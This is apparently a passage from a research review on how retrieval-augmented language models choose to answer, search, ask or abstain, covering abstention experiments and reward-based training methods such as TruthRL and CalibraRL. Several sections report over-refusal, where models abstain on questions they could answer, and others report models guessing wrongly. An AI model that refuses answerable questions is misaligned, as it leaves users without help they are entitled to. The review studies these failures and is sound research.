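The conflicting findings may be compatible if models tend to answer when passages are plausible but inadequate, and to refuse when passages are plainly irrelevant. Two experiments from 2026 come close to testing this by changing the text while keeping the question the same.

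Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 4 to 8 billion weights five passages per question. When instructed to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information, the models answered no more than 1% of the questions if none of the passages contained an answer. They answered 41.6% on average if one of the five was a genuine source in which Setiawan had replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as "Anne Archer" for the singer Tami Lynn.

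This supports the first half of the reconciliation, though the false passage counted as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. The models were checking whether the text contained an answer, which it did. The experiment didn't test text that is accurate but incomplete.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested that case with questions about which disease a drug treats. Lovastatin, for example, treats familial hyperlipidemia, but a page may mention only hyperlipidemia, the wider family of diseases. The models chose from five diseases or "Not enough information to tell". Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

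| Page about the drug | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the disease | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| Names only the family | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Names neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |

The rows cover different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 questions whose pages named the disease and made two edited versions of those pages. In one version they replaced the disease's name with that of its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the page named the family. Since everything else was the same, the partial information must have caused the difference.

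The second half of the reconciliation needs amending, because the passages that led to abstention weren't plainly irrelevant. Setiawan used passages that the retriever had ranked highly. Zhou and colleagues chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning. Rayeed and colleagues' uninformative pages were about the right drug. But these passages contained nothing that could serve as the answer. A better reconciliation is that models tend to answer when the text contains a candidate answer, such as a name or date of the right kind, and to abstain when it doesn't.

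This version also fits the differences between Xie and colleagues' question types. A search for the capital of Georgia finds Tbilisi and Atlanta, but a search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup finds no winner. They didn't set out to test this, so the fit is only suggestive.

Even the amended version doesn't explain why retrieval raises abstention in some studies and lowers it in others. In Rayeed and colleagues' three main models, a page that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page. A page that named only the family raised it by 14.7 points, so a candidate answer made the increase smaller, but abstention still rose.

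The direction of the change depends on how often the model abstained to begin with. Let r again be the share of questions with sufficient text, s the abstention rate on those questions and u the rate on the rest. With retrieval, the model's abstention rate is

r × s + (1 − r) × u.

With retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstains on about 23.5% of the hand-labelled questions (0.548 × 1.6% + 0.452 × 50.0%). Retrieval would seem to make it abstain too little if it had abstained on 80% of those questions from memory, and too much if it had abstained on 5%, even though its use of the passages would be identical in both cases.

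The two studies had very different starting rates. Gemini abstained on every FreshQA question from memory, so its rate could only fall, while Qwen refused just 3% of Zhou and colleagues' questions and had little room to go lower. This difference and the difference in r, which was 0.77 on FreshQA and zero in Zhou and colleagues' test with ten irrelevant passages, probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between Joren and colleagues' results and Zhou and colleagues' results.

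### Prompts, questions and model size

The prompt can affect abstention more than the retrieved passages do. In a small pilot for *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions about subjects such as visas and gave them reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out what it didn't cover. They aren't error rates, because an unsupported claim could still be true.

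Setiawan's models received a similar instruction in every condition, which helps explain why they almost never answered when the passages lacked the answer. The instruction made them ignore what they knew as well as what they might have guessed. A model that follows it will refuse questions it could answer from memory, which is over-refusal by Zhou and colleagues' definition.

But the prompt can't explain everything. Models often answered when given Setiawan's false passages, despite the instruction to abstain. Rayeed and colleagues told models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when a page named only a broad category, but this didn't solve the problem. Instructions seem to work well when the text has an obvious gap, but much less well when something in the text seems to fill it.

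Whether less abstention is an improvement depends on the type of question. It is always worse on Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions, but mostly better on FreshQA, where the questions have answers and the retrieved pages usually contain them. No study has tested both types of question with the same passages, so it is unclear whether models also treat passages differently depending on the question.

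Model size is a weaker explanation. Zhou and colleagues' main results come from models with about 7 billion weights, while Joren and colleagues found the largest falls in abstention in the leading models of 2024. But in Rayeed and colleagues' tests, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion weights abstained at almost the same rates. The larger version abstained on 58.6% of questions when the page named only the family and on 85.6% when it named neither. The version with 0.5 billion weights seldom abstained in either case. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of questions with sufficient evidence, compared with 21.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B. How a developer trained a model may therefore matter more than its size.

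The choice of grader can also create or hide a difference between models. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own responses to the plain prompt 10 points higher than Llama's, but the difference disappeared when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the same responses.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the passages, the prompt and the questions independently. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, provide a useful starting point. They tested models on the same questions with no paragraphs, with only distracting ones, and with one, two or all three of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Whenever there was text, they padded it to three paragraphs, so that its length didn't reveal how much of it was useful. A fuller experiment could work as follows:

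1. The researchers ask each model every question many times without passages, to measure what it knows and how often it abstains. They include questions it knows, questions it doesn't know and questions that have no answer.
2. They ask each question again with five passages. In separate conditions, the passages are off the subject, on the subject without a candidate answer, on the subject with a candidate that is too broad, on the subject with a false candidate, or sufficient and correct. For an unanswerable question, they leave out the last condition.
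3. They repeat every condition with a neutral prompt, with an instruction to use only the passages, and with an instruction that allows the model to use its memory and states the penalty for a wrong answer.
4. They test small and large models from the same family, including a current leading one.
5. A grader that can't see the passages or the prompt counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. People check a sample from every condition.

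If 30% of questions had different outcomes in two conditions, a study would need about 940 questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in abstention.

If candidate answers make models abstain less, abstention should drop between the second kind of passage and the third under all three prompts. If the passage's topic is the cause, the drop should come between the first kind and the second. If the studies disagree mainly because of their prompts, the differences in abstention between passages should shrink once every model has the same instruction. If starting rates explain most of the disagreement, models that abstain at very different rates when answering from memory should abstain at similar rates once they have the same passages.

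## Training a combined system to answer, search or abstain

A system with a search tool can answer a question from memory, search first, or abstain. If a developer can estimate how likely each answer is to be right, they can calculate which option is best. The methods below are meant to provide that estimate, either with a separate filter or by training the model itself.

### The value of each choice

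As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. An answer from memory with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p). Suppose that a search subtracts k points for the time and money it takes.

A search doesn't settle the matter, because the system still has to answer or abstain once it has read the results. Let r again be the chance that search finds sufficient text, a the model's accuracy with that text, and b its accuracy without it. If the system can tell the two cases apart, searching is worth

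r × max(0, a − λ(1 − a)) + (1 − r) × max(0, b − λ(1 − b)) − k.

Each "max" means that the system abstains when answering would lose points on average.

Take the question of who else played at the Boardwalk on the night of Oasis's first concert, with invented values of λ = 3, k = 0.1, p = 0.5, r = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1.00 |
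| Abstain | 0 |
| Search, then answer only if the text is sufficient | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.26 |
| Search, then always answer | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.1 = −0.46 |

Searching is the best choice here only if the system can still abstain afterwards. If it answers after more than 36% of its failed searches, it would score higher by abstaining at the start. In the hand-labelled cases from Joren and colleagues, leading models of 2024 answered roughly 40–50% of the questions with insufficient text, which would exceed the 36% threshold.

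A model that can search should also be more confident before it answers from memory. Without search, it needs a 75% chance of being right at λ = 3. When it can run a search worth 0.26 points, it needs (3 + 0.26) ÷ 4 = 81.5%. If it is 95% sure that the band at the Boardwalk was Oasis, it should still answer directly.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that could decline to answer after searching. It passed each question unchanged to Google Search. A model with 280 billion weights then read one page at a time, taking in as much as would fit, and wrote an answer, the page's title and a supporting quotation. Special symbols marked where the quotation began, so the program could restrict the words that followed to an exact copy of a passage from the page. This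 prevented the model from inventing a quotation, though it could still choose a misleading one.

The model wrote up to 64 answers to each question. A second model, trained on people's judgements of 33,242 pairs of answers, scored them, and the system returned the answer with the highest score. If that score was below a threshold, the system could reply "I don't know" instead.

People judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, 80% of the answers passed both tests. On 121 requests for explanations from Reddit, 67% did. When the system attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

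On Natural Questions, that threshold cut poor answers from 20 to 7 per 100 questions and good answers from 80 to 63. Losing 17 good answers to avoid 13 poor ones is worthwhile only if λ is above about 1.3. On the Reddit questions, the system lost 11 good answers and avoided 19 poor ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.6.

Raising the threshold for answering makes a system give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so it doesn't improve the trade-off between them. GopherCite's scoring model did improve the trade-off, because its scores identified poor answers better than the probabilities the answering model gave to its own text.

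A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, 59% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that having to quote evidence puts a system at a disadvantage on such questions, because few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

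### Selective answering

GopherCite's scoring model received the quotation but not the rest of the page. Joren and colleagues built a filter that also takes into account whether the retrieved text as a whole is enough to answer the question.

For commercial models, they measured confidence by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model repeatedly judge whether they were right. Another model, with 24 billion weights, labelled the text as sufficient or insufficient. A small statistical model, a logistic regression, then combined the two signals:

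chance of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × sufficiency.

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the three β values are fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. With invented values of 2, −4 and −1, an answer given with 60% confidence has a 40% chance of error if the text is insufficient and a 20% chance if it is sufficient. At λ = 3, the chance of error has to be below 25%, so the system would give the answer only if the text is sufficient.

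Joren and colleagues report that the filter raised the share of right answers among those given by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with a filter that used confidence alone at the same answer rates. On HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B when the model answered only the safest questions, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. But on MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the fitted model gave the sufficiency label no weight.

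Fine-tuning a model to abstain didn't easily give the same benefit. When Joren and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target for a fifth of Mistral 7B's training examples, the model abstained less on MuSiQue, gave more wrong answers (about 75%, up from 59%) and gave fewer right ones (23%, down from 29%). It made little difference whether they chose the "I don't know" examples at random or from questions with insufficient text.

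This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The training was unstable, and results varied widely depending on when it was stopped. The team kept the version with the most correct answers, which favours versions that guess.

### TruthRL

A developer can train a model to abstain by rewarding it according to the result of each attempt, instead of giving it fixed examples of when to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As in Search-R1, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average score for that question.

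Suppose one of two attempts abstains and the other is wrong. TruthRL scores the abstention higher, so training makes it more probable. If everything except a right answer earned −1, the two attempts would score the same and training would favor neither. When the other attempt is right, TruthRL scores the abstention below the average, so it becomes less probable. An abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold at λ = 1.

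Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a set of questions with up to 50 stored web pages each, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are average percentages for two small models:

| | Prompt only: right | Prompt only: wrong | Accuracy reward: right | Accuracy reward: wrong | TruthRL: right | TruthRL: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 32.1 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
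| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | 37.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 22.7 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 38.6 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when they were unsure. With retrieval, Llama gave more right answers after TruthRL training than with the prompt alone, and about a third as many wrong ones. In the other three rows, the models trained with TruthRL gave one to four fewer right answers per 100 questions and at least 31 fewer wrong ones.

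Rewarding only accuracy gave the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. With retrieval, TruthRL is better than accuracy-only training when λ exceeds 0.27 for Llama or 0.29 for Qwen. But a developer could add a threshold for abstaining to the accuracy-trained model. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* found that, without retrieval, this worked about as well as TruthRL. Wei and colleagues didn't test such a threshold with retrieved text, so their results don't show how much of TruthRL's advantage would remain if one were added.

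They did vary the reward for abstaining, using Llama with retrieval on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right one. Raising it again removed more right answers than wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 1.7. Varying the reward also changed the share of questions the model answered by 18 percentage points, whereas the earlier study without retrieval mostly found changes of less than five. Retrieved text may give a model clearer signs of which questions to skip, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

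The gains were smaller for stronger models. Across the four question sets, TruthRL cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 29% to 21%, while its right answers stayed at 51%. GPT-5 got 65% right and 28% wrong on the same sets, so the trained Llama is preferable only if λ is above about 1.9.

The method also needs a good grader. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade the training answers, the trained model abstained on nearly every question. Judging by the published scores, it gave no correct answers.

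### CalibraRL

TruthRL gives every wrong answer the same reward, whether the model was confident or not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, penalise confident errors more heavily. They also adjust the reward for abstaining to how often the model's other attempts at the question succeed. With their default settings, the rewards are

answer: 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

abstention: 0.5 × (2q − 1).

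Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The Brier score uses the same squared term. The value q is the estimated chance that the model answers this question correctly in less than half of its attempts.

The method estimates q by first treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updating on the attempts in the group. Suppose eight attempts contain two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The updated estimate is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 2 and 1 + 4. For a 50% cut-off, q equals the chance of at least three heads in seven coin tosses, which is 99/128, or 0.77. The reward for abstaining is therefore 0.5 × (2 × 0.77 − 1) = 0.27.

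The next table compares the two methods on this group, using invented confidences. The last two columns show how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt, calculated as the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Attempt | TruthRL reward | CalibraRL reward | TruthRL push | CalibraRL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | 0.995 | 1.51 | 1.35 |
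| Right, 60% confident | 1 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Wrong, 90% confident (two attempts) | −1 | −1.405 | −0.90 | −1.13 |
| Wrong, 40% confident (two attempts) | −1 | −1.08 | −0.90 | −0.79 |
| Abstained (two attempts) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

CalibraRL doubles the incentive to abstain on this question. If four of the six answers had been right, the reward for abstaining would have been −0.27. More attempts make the estimate more reliable, so eight right and 16 wrong would raise the reward to 0.45. As in TruthRL, abstaining breaks even when about 50% of answers are right, but the incentive on either side of that point is stronger.

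Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, giving every method the same five Wikipedia passages per question. They report precision, which is attempted accuracy, and "truthfulness", which is the share of responses that were right or abstained. Wei and colleagues use "truthfulness" for right answers minus wrong ones, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. These are averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with the first three columns calculated from the published scores:

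| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% | 64.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 68.7% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% | 60.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% | 65.2% | 80.8% |

With CalibraRL, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama gave about six fewer of each per 100 questions, so the two methods score about the same at λ = 1. Llama's precision and truthfulness both rose because it abstained more, which can raise either measure.

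Removing either the confidence penalty or the adjustable abstention reward from the reward function lowered average precision by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues used a single random seed for all runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The paper also reports a 30.8% cut in expected calibration error. This measure sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Across both models and all three question sets, the average gap fell from 35 points to 24. The comparison is with the models before training, and the paper gives no such figure for TruthRL, so the confidence penalty may not have caused the improvement.

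Abstaining more can reduce calibration error without making a model less confident. The error is measured only on attempted answers, so an overconfident model's score improves if it skips questions it would get wrong. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on attempted answers rose from 43% to 69%, while its calibration error fell from 32 points to 19. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 75% to 88%.

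### Asking the user

Sometimes an answer depends on details about the user that are in neither the weights nor the web. If someone asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay, the system may find the right law but still need to know how long they have worked for their employer. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) adds the option of asking the user. In the arithmetic above, a clarifying question counts as a search with the user as the source. It is worthwhile if the user probably knows the missing detail and the answer would improve enough to justify an extra turn.

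Baidya describes the choice to answer, ask or abstain in terms of expected value, but uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a version of Mistral 7B, the "planner", to make it. The planner receives the question, facts from a graph of linked names, and lists of known and missing details. The main score is the average F1 over the three actions, which measures how well the planner picks each action, not how accurate its answers are. The planner scored 55.6% and the best system without this training scored 35.3%, but they were tested on different test sets.

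Asking was the weakest of the three, with an F1 of 32.6%. The planner chose correctly for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of those in longer conversations. Baidya attributes the drop to the 512-token prompt limit, which often cut off earlier turns.

Even the overall score may be too high, because the planner's input could reveal the right choice. The instructions for preparing the data required the list of missing details to be empty whenever the correct action was to answer. Baidya also removed questions that should have been answered but had no facts in the graph, so answering was never the correct action when the graph was empty. The test questions went through the same preparation.

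PassiveQA makes a good case for asking, but it doesn't show that its training reduces wrong answers. According to its abstract, the planner lowered the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8%. But in the results table, 33.8% is the rate for an untrained system that used fixed rules, and there is no rate for the planner.

### Training the search itself

TruthRL and CalibraRL train a model to answer or abstain, but not to decide when to search, because it is given passages whether or not it needs them. Search-R1 trains a model to search, but its reward scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect on abstention, using questions whose evidence had been deleted from the collection. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of them before Search-R1 training and on 3–14%, depending on the run, after at most 100 steps.

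*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines the two kinds of training. Its agent can search repeatedly before it answers or gives a reply such as "not enough information". To train all three choices, a developer could give 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and subtract k for each search. A failed search followed by an abstention would score −k, which is still far better than a wrong guess.

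It is unclear how well these gains would carry over to the open web. TruthRL's results are encouraging, since a model trained on stored web pages also did better with Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA, Llama's right answers rose from 45% to 52%, and its wrong answers fell from 49% to 15%. But on MuSiQue it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so at λ = 1 it would have scored a little better by always abstaining.

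CalibraRL transferred less evenly between datasets, including those that use the same Wikipedia passages. After training on TriviaQA, Llama's net score at λ = 1 was 9.7 on Natural Questions and −1.4 on HotpotQA. Models trained on the same dataset they were tested on scored 14.4 and 5.1, respectively.

The open web also contains false pages, which the filters may not catch. GopherCite relied on whatever Google returned, and a false page that states an answer counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. Because the training reward depends on the reference answer, a model could learn to discount false pages, but only if its training includes them.

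Search agents can also stop too early when several pages repeat the same claim. In *EchoSpec*'s tests, agents weighed the primary evidence well when they found it, but the repeated claims filled the top results and led them to stop searching. They reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of searches when one page repeated the claim, but in only 20–31% when eight did. Penalizing each search could make this worse, because an agent that keeps looking after several pages agree receives a larger penalty and, on most training questions, ends up with the same answer.
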